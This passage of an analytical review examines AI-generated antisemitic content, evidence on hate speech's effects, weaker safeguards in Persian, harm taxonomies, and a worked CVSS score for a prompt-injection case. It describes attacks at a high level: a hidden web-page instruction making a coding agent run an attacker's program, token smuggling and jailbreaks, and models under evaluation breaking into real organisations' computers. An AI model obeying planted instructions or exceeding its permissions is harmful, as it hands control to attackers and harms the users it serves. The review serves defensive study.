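About a third of the posts showed Jews as greedy, for instance chasing coins. Another 21.5% mocked, denied or justified the Holocaust, sometimes as fake trailers for children's films. A further 21.2% celebrated or justified violence after real events. One creator's song about the bombing of Tel Aviv spread across all the major platforms during Israel's war with Iran in June 2025.

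CyberWell's analysts searched for antisemitic keywords, used AI detection tools and checked each post by hand. They were looking for antisemitism, so their sample can't show how common it is. Almost all the posts (98.4%) date from June 2025 or later, which CyberWell interprets as a sharp rise. Closer attention after the song appeared could also explain part of this pattern.

As an advocacy group, CyberWell also has an interest in showing that the problem is serious. It uses the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which is controversial where it covers criticism of Israel, and adds two categories of its own. But much of the sample, such as cartoons of Jews chasing coins, is antisemitic on any reasonable definition.

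The sample contains little evidence about text from language models. Most of the posts were videos, images or songs, and only 8.1% came from X, where most posts are text. The analysts identified posts as AI-generated by platform labels, watermarks, visible signs of AI or the users' own statements. A generated comment usually has none of these, so the search would probably have missed it.

### How much does moderation remove?

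Platforms had removed 63.5% of the generated posts by the time CyberWell checked. CyberWell's *The State of Online Antisemitism 2025* gives a removal rate of 52.4% for antisemitic posts in general, which might suggest that platforms are stricter with generated ones.

The difference disappears after adjusting for the mix of platforms. X removes the least, and it supplied 37% of the posts in the general sample. If X had the same weight in the generated sample, that sample's removal rate would fall to about 50%. TikTok removed 88.2% of generated posts and 88.8% of all antisemitic posts. Meta removed a larger share of generated posts than of antisemitic posts in general, and X removed a smaller share.

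These rates are probably higher than those for hateful posts that no specialist has noticed. CyberWell, a "trusted flagger" that can report posts to Meta, TikTok and YouTube through a special channel, asked platforms to remove the Tel Aviv song everywhere.

Hateful posts can also reach many people even when platforms remove most of them. Platforms removed 87.3% of the posts that called for, glorified or justified violence against Jews, but such posts still received a third of all the views in the sample, about the same as their share of posts. Many must have stayed up long enough to be widely viewed.

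The posts that remained online were mostly less explicit. Some used coded language, such as "6 million pizzas" for the Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and others carried labels such as "#satire". Such labels make moderation harder because some of the posts really are satire.

### Does hate speech make readers more prejudiced?

In *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) propose that people who often see hate speech get used to it, and then think less of the people it insults and want more distance from them.

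The researchers ran two national surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment with 76. According to The Journalist's Resource, Polish adults in the first survey rated how offensive six examples of hate speech were. They also said how often they came across such language and whether they would accept a member of the targeted minorities as a neighbour, colleague or relative.

People who saw more hate speech found it less offensive, and those who found it less offensive were more prejudiced. But among people who were equally sensitive to hate speech, those who saw more of it were less prejudiced. The researchers could not explain this. Perhaps people who care about minorities notice more of the abuse.

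The experiment matters more than a survey because a survey can't show whether exposure causes prejudice. Students exposed to a series of hateful examples found hate speech less offensive than a control group did, and were more prejudiced against its victims.

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies published up to 2021, including the one above. It reports effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. At d = 0.5, the average person in one group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

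For the Polish experiment they give d = −0.47 and describe it as a fall in people's intention to discriminate, the opposite of what Soral and colleagues reported. The most likely explanation is a mix-up over the direction of the scale. If a high score meant more willingness to accept minorities, a negative effect would mean more prejudice. The margin of error runs from −0.93 to −0.01, so the experiment was too small to tell a large effect from a trivial one.

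In the combined results of eight experiments with 1,803 participants, exposure to hate speech made attitudes toward the targeted groups more negative (d = 0.41, with a margin of error from 0.005 to 0.82). Without the study that had the most unusual result, the estimate falls to 0.19, and the true effect could easily be zero.

Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When Madriaza and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimate fell to −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. The adjustment is unreliable with only eight studies, but the review's conclusion that exposure has a "significant negative impact" sounds stronger than these figures justify.

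### Effects on the people targeted

Hate speech may harm members of the group it targets even if it persuades no one. *Hate Speech* (Ruscher, 2024) lists anxiety and depression among the effects on them.

Madriaza and colleagues found two experiments on depression, with 187 participants in total and a very large combined effect (d = 1.1). If that effect were typical, the average person exposed to hate speech would have more symptoms than 86% of people who weren't exposed. Five surveys with 1,933 participants found a much weaker link (0.27). This seems more believable, though depressed people might also notice or remember more abuse.

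The effects of reading hate speech are also hard to separate from the effects of being targeted by it. People who see a lot of hate speech online are much more likely to be victims of it themselves (d = 0.72), so a survey that finds more depression among them may partly be measuring the effect of direct threats and insults.

Two experiments by the same researcher found that exposure to hate speech reduced trust between Muslims and non-Muslims (d = −0.31). This loss of trust harms the group as a whole, and it could persist after an individual has forgotten the post.

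### Social media and attacks on refugees in Germany

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) gives the most detailed evidence on violence. It covers 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 German municipalities between January 2015 and February 2017. Two-thirds involved damage to refugees' homes, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson attacks.

The researchers used the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, to measure two things. The number of posts there each week that contained the German word for "refugee" showed how prominent the subject was nationally. The share of a town's residents who were active on the page showed how exposed the town was. Leaving out some control variables, their model is

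attacks per refugee = β × (local AfD page users per resident × national refugee posts that week) + town effect + week effect + error

The town effect accounts for places that are always more violent, and the week effect accounts for events that affect the whole country. So β measures whether attacks rise more in highly exposed towns when refugees are discussed more on the page.

Attacks rose more in towns with greater exposure during heated weeks, which had about 123 more refugee posts than quiet ones. For two towns one standard deviation apart in exposure, the difference in the rise equaled 35% of the average attack rate.

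Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) argued that an earlier version of the study compared two things that were essentially the same. Where hostility to refugees is strong, people may both post about them and attack them, without the posts causing the attacks.

Müller and Schwarz used outages to test whether Facebook contributed to the attacks. Attacks were about 40% below average in weeks with one of eight major Facebook outages, and about 70% below average in towns with a severe internet outage. The link between posts and attacks also disappeared during outages. An outage doesn't make a town less hostile, so this is evidence that Facebook played a part.

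The evidence from local outages is weaker than it looks, however. Severe outages covered only 313 town-weeks, in which about two attacks would be expected at the average rate of 0.007 per town per week. The national Facebook outages affected many more potential attacks, but there were only eight such outages. When the researchers assigned outages at random, about 3% of the fake internet outages and 5% of the fake Facebook outages gave results at least as strong as the real ones.

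Besides blocking hate speech, an outage also cuts people off from news, private messages and groups where they might plan an attack. Müller and Schwarz conclude only that social media can spread hatred that has other causes.

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, a later study by Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, comes closer to isolating the effect of the posts themselves. It examined a German law that fines platforms for failing to remove hateful posts. Posts became less hateful, and anti-refugee crimes fell by 1% for each standard deviation increase in a town's exposure. This suggests that removing some hateful posts prevents far fewer attacks than switching off Facebook would.

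Müller and Schwarz also found a link between Twitter use and anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* and confirmed that hate crimes were 32% higher for each standard deviation increase in Twitter use. Their check makes a calculation error unlikely, but Twitter use is a very rough measure of exposure to hate speech.

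Madriaza and colleagues report a combined effect for hate crimes of almost exactly zero (d = −0.016), which seems to contradict this. But nearly all the observations in that figure apparently come from the German study. Most towns have no attacks in most weeks and a few have several, so the standard deviation is very large compared with the average, and even a 35% rise gives a d of only about 0.01.

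### Do these findings apply to generated text?

None of these studies tested how people react to hate speech generated by a language model. For the findings to apply to generated text, it would have to affect readers in much the same way, add to the hate speech they already see, and reach people whose feelings or behaviour it could change.

Many readers of a generated insult won't realise that a machine wrote it, though those who do may dismiss it. A campaign of abuse could be worse for a target who doesn't realise. A journalist who receives 500 abusive messages may believe that hundreds of strangers hate them, when one person with a language model sent them all.

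Timing and subject probably matter as well. In Germany, the AfD page's posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. Its posts about refugees were also less closely linked to attacks when Brexit, Donald Trump's election or the European football championship dominated the news. Large amounts of generic abuse may therefore cause little violence, while a well-timed video or song about a recent event could cause more. Generative tools make it easy to produce one within hours.

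If Soral and colleagues are right about desensitisation, the volume of hate speech is a danger in itself, because each post makes the next seem more normal. Generated hate speech could also provoke people to write their own. Madriaza and colleagues combined two studies of about 11 million online comments and found that hateful comments tend to attract more hateful comments (d = 0.51). Neither study ruled out other explanations, such as a news story that angered many people at once.

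### Weaker protection in some languages

Earlier research generally found that models' safeguards were weaker in languages with less training text. Lent and colleagues warn that security research risks neglecting these languages. The gap remained in spring 2026, at least for Persian.

ADL's *Lost in Translation* (July 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 with eight questions about antisemitism and the war with Iran, each asked ten times in English and ten times in Persian. All four models were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English.

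One question was whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a common insult in Persian. Gemini called the word antisemitic in English, but in Persian it mostly discussed national interests and strategy. When asked whether Trump was a puppet of the Jews, Grok firmly rejected the idea in English, but one of its Persian answers said only that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense".

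ADL suggests that Persian training text often contains the insult but rarely includes an explanation of what is wrong with it. That can't fully account for the problem, because the Persian answers were also worse on plain facts. Some treated the war as hypothetical when it had already begun, and ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English but none in Persian.

The study has several weaknesses:

- ADL reports 800 responses, but eight questions, four models, two languages and ten repetitions make 640.
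- The researchers compared the answers by reading them and did not score them, so there is no measure of the gap's size.
- They read the Persian answers in a machine translation, and a native speaker checked only 20.
- Some questions, such as whether Americans were dying for Israel, are partly political, so the best answer is open to dispute.

The examples are still clear enough to show a real difference. But ADL tested how models answer loaded questions, not whether they will write hate speech on request. A model could give a weak answer about a slur and still refuse to write abuse. All four companies have released newer models since. In a press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), ADL asks AI companies to audit their safeguards in every language they support.

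Platforms' moderation can also be uneven. JNS's *X removed none of reported posts using anti-Jewish Arabic slur* describes another CyberWell study, from June 2026, of posts containing the Arabic for "son of a Jew". X had removed none of the flagged posts, compared with 20% in the mostly English sample of generated posts. The two samples contained different kinds of post, so language may not be the reason for the difference.

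### Does it matter who or what writes the hate?

People were producing plenty of hate speech before language models could. Madriaza and colleagues cite surveys in which 53% of Americans, 48% of Finns and 39% of Britons aged 15 to 30 had seen hateful material online. A few more machine-generated comments may make little difference to someone who already scrolls past dozens of hateful ones a day.

How widely hate speech spreads may therefore matter more than how much is produced. In CyberWell's sample, one Instagram account that made fake news reports supplied 5.5% of the posts and received 18.6% of the views. Its posts averaged about 330,000 views each, compared with 85,000 for the other posts in the sample. Instagram had a quarter of all the posts and 62% of the views. Slowing the spread of posts from a few popular accounts would probably prevent more exposure than stopping hundreds of obscure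 accounts from using AI.

Producing hate speech and distributing it are hard to separate, because better content spreads further. A comment claiming that something was "promised" to the Jews 3,000 years ago was already a popular taunt when users turned it into videos with Google's Veo 3 in July 2025. Few of them could have animated it themselves. The simulated campaigns in HateBench showed that models can also help people get round moderation.

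### When filters silence the people they should protect

Stricter filters would remove more hate speech, but also more harmless posts. These mistakes may affect the targeted groups most, because detectors tend to overrate the toxicity of text about minorities. People who describe abuse they have received may also have to quote it, and a filter that reacts to slurs could delete their complaints.

Coded hate speech makes this problem worse. CyberWell wants platforms to recognise it better, and notes that videos that portray Jews as greedy often include Jewish words and music. A crude filter that learned to associate those features with antisemitism would flag ordinary posts by Jews. Some users also insult Jews with the juice box emoji, though it usually has its ordinary meaning.

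Laws can encourage this kind of mistake. If a platform faces a fine for leaving a hateful post up but no penalty for deleting a harmless one, its safest choice is to delete anything doubtful. Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán, in *Moderating Without Censuring*, argue that the German law reduced hate without harming public debate, though they accept that safety and free expression remain hard to balance. Even if they are right, a small minority could lose many legitimate posts without much effect on public debate as a whole.

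Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, recommend clear, narrow rules based on existing law. They also suggest using language models to soften hateful posts instead of removing them, which would keep the writer's point without the abuse. Current models may not be ready for this, since the nine that Im and colleagues tested often refused to do it. Softening would also attribute to people words they didn't write, and a polite version of a claim that Jews control the banks might persuade more readers than the original.

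## How do researchers classify and rank these harms?

Researchers classify these harms in at least three ways: by what an attacker does to a system, by who gets hurt, or by what a model's output contains. No scheme works equally well for leaked data, remote code execution and hate speech. The scores security teams use to rank flaws work best for code execution and worst for hate speech.

Three cases show where the schemes differ:

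- **Medical note:** A relative uses a patient's appointment details to get an HIV diagnosis out of a model trained on medical notes.
- **Agent:** An instruction hidden on a web page makes a developer's coding agent run the attacker's program.
- **Hate campaign:** Someone has a language model write 500 abusive messages about an ethnic group and sends them to a journalist who belongs to it.

### Schemes that ask what the attacker breaks or gains

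Security specialists traditionally classify attacks by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity means that information is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. Availability means that people can use the system when they need it.

Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, use these properties to label the threats described in 198 works on language-model security. The review covers attacks on systems that contain language models but not the consequences of misuse, so it is of little use to someone who studies hate speech.

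Vassilev and colleagues also cover misuse in their NIST taxonomy, but they deliberately don't list kinds of misuse, because attackers use much the same techniques to get past a model's restrictions whatever they want it to write. This is convenient for people building defences, but it puts hate speech in the same category as instructions for making a weapon.

Wang and Luan sort attacks into four directions. In a "model to data" attack, the attacker uses a model to learn about data, as in training-data extraction. In a "data to model" attack, the attacker uses data to change what a model does, as in backdoors and jailbreaks. The other two are "data to data", such as removing a watermark, and "model to model", such as copying a company's model by querying it.

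The best-known list for software developers is the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which OWASP (2026) updated in August. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. The ten risks, in order, are:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs)
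4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (letting an attacker run up huge computing costs)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

### Schemes that ask who is hurt, and schemes for content

Social schemes start with people. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger and colleagues list six areas of risk, and they published a revised version in 2022. The areas include discrimination and toxicity, information hazards such as privacy leaks, and malicious uses. Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, go further towards asking how people suffer. They distinguish five kinds of harm:

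- representational harm, such as demeaning a social group
- allocative harm, such as losing a job or a loan
- quality-of-service harm, when a system works worse for some people
- interpersonal harm, such as harassment or a loss of privacy
- harm to society as a whole

*LLM Harms*, the 2025 taxonomy by Chen and colleagues, covers harms from a model's training through its use. It is based on 200 studies and ten interviews with safety engineers and policymakers. Its five categories are harms before deployment, harms from direct output, misuse, societal and systemic harms, and harms in particular applications such as education.

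Content schemes list the categories that a filter checks for. Meta's Llama Guard 3 (2024), a model that checks what users and chatbots write, has 14 categories. They include privacy, hate and code-interpreter abuse, so one list covers all three harms discussed here. The filter only has to determine whether a text belongs to a category, which is much easier than estimating how much harm the text would do.

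### Three cases in eight schemes

| Scheme | Medical note | Agent | Hate campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Confidentiality | All three | None |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Privacy | Integrity, privacy and perhaps availability | Misuse, if the model had restrictions to get past |
| Wang and Luan | Model to data | No clear place | Data to model, if it took a jailbreak |
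| OWASP | Sensitive information disclosure | Prompt injection, excessive agency, improper output handling | No entry |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Information hazards | Malicious uses, at a stretch | Discrimination and toxicity, malicious uses |
| Shelby and colleagues | Interpersonal | No entry until someone suffers a loss | Representational and interpersonal |
| Chen and colleagues | Training-data harms, security and privacy attacks | Security and privacy attacks | Deliberate harmful content, democratic and social harms |
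| Llama Guard 3 | Privacy | Code-interpreter abuse, if the model writes the code | Hate |

The hate campaign fits the security schemes badly because the attacker may not break anything. The model writes text and the email system delivers it, both working as designed. Five hundred messages might fill the journalist's inbox, which is technically an attack on availability, but that label leaves out what is wrong with the messages. If the attacker downloads a model that never refuses, even the NIST category of misuse doesn't apply, because there are no restrictions to get past. OWASP's guidance does mention hateful content, but as a possible effect of prompt injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

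Remote code execution through an agent is a serious security failure, but running a program doesn't hurt anyone until the program does something harmful, so a scheme that classifies harms by their effect on people has no category for it. Llama Guard could also miss it. In the AutoJack attack, for example, the model wrote no harmful code for a filter to find.

OWASP does not give remote code execution a single rank. In its list, the agent case belongs under the first, third and tenth risks. The hidden instruction is prompt injection, the agent's power to run any program is excessive agency, and running the model's output without checking it is improper output handling. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) adds that OWASP has a separate list for agents and advises developers to read both.

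This happens because the list mixes attacks, such as prompt injection, with flaws, such as excessive agency, and events, such as disclosure. The double entries in *LLM Harms* have a similar cause. The medical note appears once for the training that put it in the model and again for the attack that extracted it. In both schemes, giving a case several labels makes more sense than arguing about which one is right.

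### How OWASP decided its order

Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied on a vote by practitioners. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

The two sources differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. They put misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top of the incident record.

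OWASP says few successful prompt injections reach public databases because companies work hard to stop them. That is plausible, but the same argument could justify a high ranking for almost any risk that rarely causes trouble. People may also record some prompt injections under other categories. If an injected instruction exposes customers' records, for example, someone could reasonably file the case as a disclosure. Ma and colleagues also found that public vulnerability databases mostly contain ordinary software flaws.

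The ranking is best read as informed opinion about where developers should spend their time. It does not measure how much people suffer from each risk. Security practitioners voted on the order, and they are rarely the people whom a leaked medical diagnosis would hurt most.

### Does the division into immediate and systemic harms work?

Lent and colleagues give examples of immediate and systemic harms but don't define either term. A natural reading is that an immediate harm follows directly from one successful attack on an identifiable victim, while a systemic harm builds up across a group or society through many uses of a system. They write that harms "can range" from one to the other, which suggests a spectrum.

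Their examples fit this reading, but counterexamples are easy to find. A leak can be systemic, as when ScatterLab's misuse of private messages affected 600,000 people. If patients expected their records to leak, some might stop telling doctors about embarrassing symptoms, though none of the experiments on medical models tested this. Remote code execution can also spread far beyond its first victim if a hijacked coding agent adds a backdoor to a popular program.

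Hate speech can cause immediate harm. The journalist in the example is an identifiable person who receives all 500 messages within hours and may be afraid to go to work the next day.

The trouble is that "immediate" and "systemic" each combine several properties that don't always go together. Four of them are worth separating:

| Harm | Speed | Victims | Can anyone undo it? | Distance from the cause |
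|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relative learns one patient's diagnosis | Minutes | One | No | Short |
| The patient then loses their job | Weeks | One | Partly, through a new job or compensation | Longer, because an employer has to act on the news |
| A hijacked agent adds a backdoor to a popular program | Minutes to plant, perhaps months to spread | Everyone who installs it | Partly, because owners can replace keys but can't recall stolen files | Several steps |
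| A journalist receives 500 abusive messages | Hours | One directly, perhaps others who hear about it | Partly | Short |
| Models repeat a stereotype in millions of ordinary answers | Years | A whole group | Slowly, if at all | Long, and very hard to trace |

These entries are rough judgements, but they show why one label is not enough to describe a harm. The leaked diagnosis causes harm that is quick and permanent but affects few people. The backdoor also starts causing harm quickly, but it can harm thousands of people.

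How quickly a harm occurs matters most for prevention, because nobody can step in after a relative has read a leaked diagnosis. The number of victims affects how much a society should spend on a defence. Reversibility affects what victims need, since a bank can replace a stolen card number but a clinic can't replace a leaked medical history. Distance from the cause mostly affects how hard the harm is to prove. A court can establish much more easily that a program deleted a hospital's files than that a chatbot's stereotypes kept someone from being promoted.

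Lent and colleagues' distinction is still a reasonable warning to researchers who think only about break-ins. It is misleading when people treat hate speech as inherently "systemic" and leaks and code execution as inherently "immediate".

### Other meanings of "systemic"

The word "systemic" also has different meanings in other schemes. In *LLM Harms*, Chen and colleagues have a category of societal and systemic harms, which covers economic disruption, damage to democracy and unequal access to technology. They put the deliberate creation of harmful content under misuse, so Lent and colleagues' example of a systemic harm mainly belongs in that category.

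The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for dangers that come from the advanced capabilities of the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can arise because the model is so widely used or because it could damage health, safety, rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has these advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, including adversarial testing and incident reporting.

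The EU's use of the term therefore depends first on the model. A hate campaign written with a small model such as Mistral-7B-Instruct could contribute to a systemic harm as Lent and colleagues use the term, but the model is far below the Act's threshold. A very capable model that could help criminals break into thousands of companies might pose a systemic risk under the Act, even though each break-in would be an immediate harm.

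### How a CVSS score is built

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The non-profit organisation FIRST owns it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sets out four groups of measures:

- Base metrics describe the flaw itself.
- Threat metrics cover changing facts, such as whether criminals already exploit it.
- Environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the score for its own computers.
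- Supplemental metrics add information without changing the score.

Version 4.0 takes its scores from a table that experts helped to build. The older version 3.1 uses a formula, which makes it easier to work through by hand. An analyst makes eight choices, using definitions from FIRST. For the agent case, reasonable choices are:

| Metric | Choice | Reason | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The instruction is on a public web page | 0.85 |
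| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker has no account on the developer's computer | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Required | The developer must give the agent a task that leads it to the page | 0.62 |
| Scope | Unchanged | The program runs under the same account as the agent | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | High | The program can read the developer's files | 0.56 |
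| Integrity | High | It can change them | 0.56 |
| Availability | High | It can delete them | 0.56 |

The rest is arithmetic, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* also explains. The first step combines the three kinds of damage:

impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915

The formula multiplies what remains undamaged, so each further loss adds less than the one before. A total loss of confidentiality alone would give 0.56, and adding the other two losses raises this to 0.915. The next steps are:

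impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

base score = 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8

A score of 8.8 counts as "high", since "critical" starts at 9.0. If the attack needed no action by the developer, it would score 9.8, the same score GitLab gave the first Flowise flaw.

The developer can then adjust the score for their own setup. If the agent runs in a container that holds just a copy of one project, the attacker can do only limited damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the score falls to 6.3.

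### Where analysts can disagree

Analysts could disagree about how to rate attack complexity. FIRST defines complexity as low when an attacker can expect the attack to work repeatedly. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, agents followed a planted instruction in about a fifth of runs. One analyst could argue that success depends on chance and choose "high", which lowers the score from 8.8 to 7.5. Another could argue for "low" because the attacker only has to wait for more agents to visit the page.

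In version 4.0, FIRST clarifies that complexity doesn't depend on how many attempts an attack takes. A separate metric covers attacks that work only under certain conditions. But the examples come from conventional software, and it isn't obvious whether a model's trained resistance to injection is such a condition or a security mechanism the attacker must get around.

The score also depends on scope, which is whether the damage crosses a security boundary. If the agent was supposed to be in a sealed environment and the program escaped from it, the score would rise to 9.6. Small differences between scores for prompt injection flaws are therefore not very meaningful.

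### What CVSS leaves out

The medical note is harder to score than the agent. Suppose the model is available online. The only loss is of confidentiality, which could be rated "high" or "low". FIRST allows "high" for a small leak with a direct, serious impact, such as a stolen administrator's password. Leaking an HIV diagnosis is certainly serious for the patient, but the definition of "low" refers to loss to the affected component, a piece of software or hardware, and revealing a diagnosis causes no loss to the model.

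The analyst must also decide whether the attack counts as complex because the attacker needs the patient's appointment details. Depending on these two choices, the same leak can score from 3.7 ("low") to 7.5 ("high").

The hate campaign scores zero because it doesn't damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any system. The formula counts how easy an attack is only if the attack has at least one of these impacts. A generous analyst could call a jailbreak a slight loss of integrity, which might give a score of 5.3, but a jailbreak that produced one rude poem would then get the same score as one that produced the whole campaign.

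CVSS measures severity, which is only part of risk. FIRST excludes the number of affected customers, financial losses and threats to life from the system in its specification, and expects organisations to consider them separately.

Version 4.0 adds some of the missing information through supplemental metrics, including one for physical injury to people and one for recovery. Rapid7 (2023) describes recovery as a system's ability to resume working after an attack. The metric does not cover whether the people harmed can recover. A patient whose diagnosis has leaked cannot make it secret again, even though the medical model still works.

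Few people may see these additions, because the US government's vulnerability database, the NVD, has published assessments of the base metrics only. According to SecurityWeek, healthcare specialists have long complained that CVSS scores can mislead, and version 3.1 lets industries add their own measures for privacy or safety. A hospital could use this to give extra weight to a leaked diagnosis, but its scores would then not be directly comparable with everyone else's.

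### What DREAD adds

DREAD is a simpler method that covers five factors: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In a common version, an analyst rates each from 0 to 10 and averages the ratings. Its main advantage for these harms is that it includes the number of people affected.

*Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) uses DREAD to rank fifty attacks on language models in schools and universities. It rates four as critical: token smuggling, adversarial prompts, direct injection and multi-step jailbreaks. Token smuggling means breaking a forbidden word into pieces so that a filter misses it. An attacker can carry out several of these four attacks by typing text, without access to the model's weights.

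Zahid and colleagues' results can't show whether hate speech or leaked data is worse for students. The researchers left out studies that dealt only with privacy and studies of attacks launched with language models, so their study would not have covered a student who used a chatbot to write racist messages about a classmate.

They also describe DREAD's criteria as independent. That seems doubtful, because an attack that is easy to carry out is often easy to repeat. If two criteria partly measure the same thing, easy attacks get inflated scores.

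Averaging can also give very different harms the same score. Suppose one attack rates 9 for damage and 1 for affected users, another rates 1 for damage and 9 for affected users, and their other three ratings are equal. Both get the same final score, even though the first might ruin a single student's life and the second might mildly annoy a whole university.

DREAD also counts users, and the people insulted in a hate campaign may never have used the model. Even if an analyst counts them, individual victims' ratings leave out damage to relations between groups, such as the loss of trust between Muslims and non-Muslims that hate speech caused in experiments.

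### Should there be a single scale?

The strongest reason for a single scale is that a security team with 300 known flaws and time to fix 20 needs some way to order them. A shared method also makes it harder for a software company to play down its own flaws. FIRST emphasises that CVSS works the same way for every supplier and that anyone can see how an analyst reached a score.

A company that refuses to compare different harms still weighs them when it sets its budget. If it spends ten times as much on preventing break-ins as on moderating abuse, it has already decided how much each matters to it. Giving each harm a numerical weight would at least make that decision visible, so that people could object to it.

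But putting all three harms on a common scale would require weighing them against each other, and there is no good way to do that. Someone would have to decide how many leaked diagnoses are as bad as a hospital losing its files for a day. A patient, a hospital manager and an insurer would probably give very different answers.

The evidence also varies too much in quality to score all three harms on one scale. Giving each a 7 would suggest that researchers know all three equally well. Researchers can demonstrate that an attacker's code ran. They can count how many diagnoses a model revealed, but not how many people lost jobs as a result. For hate speech, even the effect on readers' prejudice is uncertain.

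A low score can also lead a company to do nothing. If it fixes only flaws rated 7 or higher, it won't act on a hate campaign that scores zero, however many people complain. A manager may take the zero to mean that there is no harm, when CVSS doesn't measure this kind of harm.

A better approach is to use scores only to compare similar cases and to publish the facts behind them. FIRST already requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include the choices that produced it. For harms to people, a useful record would also give the number of victims, the worst consequence for any one of them, whether that consequence can be reversed, and whether the victims had chosen to use the system. A case that is worse on all of these measures clearly ranks higher, but somebody still has to decide which case to deal with first when the measures conflict, such as when one leak exposes 600,000 people's ordinary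 messages and another exposes one person's HIV status to a violent partner.

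## Can the research itself cause harm?

Yes, it can. Models under evaluation have broken into real organisations' computers, and one YouTuber's experiment put tens of thousands of machine-written posts on a message board without its users' consent. Researchers mostly worry, though, that criminals will reuse the attacks they publish. Such reuse is harder to document, and many papers never mention it.

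### The survey of 80 papers

Lent and colleagues examined whether NLP security researchers follow three customs of cybersecurity: minimizing harm, telling a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it, and releasing enough detail for other defenders to act on. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP research, for "security" together with "adversarial", "backdoor", "data recreation", "inversion" or "instance encoding". They left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid influencing the results. They kept papers with clearly relevant titles and checked the abstracts when titles were unclear. All 80 papers were peer-reviewed, with 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

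The team then coded each paper by hand. To find a discussion of ethics, they looked for a section on the subject, then read the parts where authors usually reflect on their work, and finally searched the whole text for "ethic". They looked for signs of disclosure in much the same way, using search words such as "contact" and "company". When a paper linked to its code, they opened the link to check for content.

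| What the team looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 41 of 80 papers (51%) |
| Mention of possible misuse | 37% |
| Mention of "dual use" | None |
| Statement that the researchers had reported the flaw before publishing | None |
| No usable public code | 36% |
| English among the languages studied | 97% |

No paper mentioned disclosure, which is striking but hard to interpret. The team could record only what the papers mentioned, so a researcher who emailed a company and didn't write about it would count as a "no". Many papers also attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, or older public models such as BERT, so reporting the attack might have achieved little. That explanation doesn't apply to the papers that attacked OpenAI's models, and they were no clearer about whether anyone had told the company.

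The figure for code is also ambiguous because an author who deliberately withheld a dangerous program falls into the same 36% as one whose link had broken. Lent and colleagues treat missing code as a failing because it slows down defenders who want to reproduce an attack.

To check the survey's coverage, the team started from 11 widely cited papers and found 223,078 works that cite them. Of these, 2,782 had titles or abstracts containing "secur", "attack" or "defen", and about 200 of those had appeared at the main NLP conferences and journals. The 200 included 70 of the 80 surveyed papers, so the survey covers roughly a third of the work published in those venues but only about 2.5% of the wider field. It leaves out papers without peer review, where the team fears standards are worse, and specialist security conferences, where standards may be better because some have their own ethics reviewers.

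### Can a defence be misused?

The surveyed researchers disagreed about whether their work carried any risk. Papers on backdoors mentioned misuse most often and papers on adversarial attacks least often. Some researchers who proposed defences wrote that misuse was unlikely or impossible, and one group presented its defence as morally noble. Another group warned that criminals could study its defence to learn how to get past it.

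The warning is more convincing, because an attacker who knows the defence can train against it, as with rounded embeddings. Hardly any security method is "impossible to misuse", though publishing a defence may still do far more good than harm.

### Tests that reach real people

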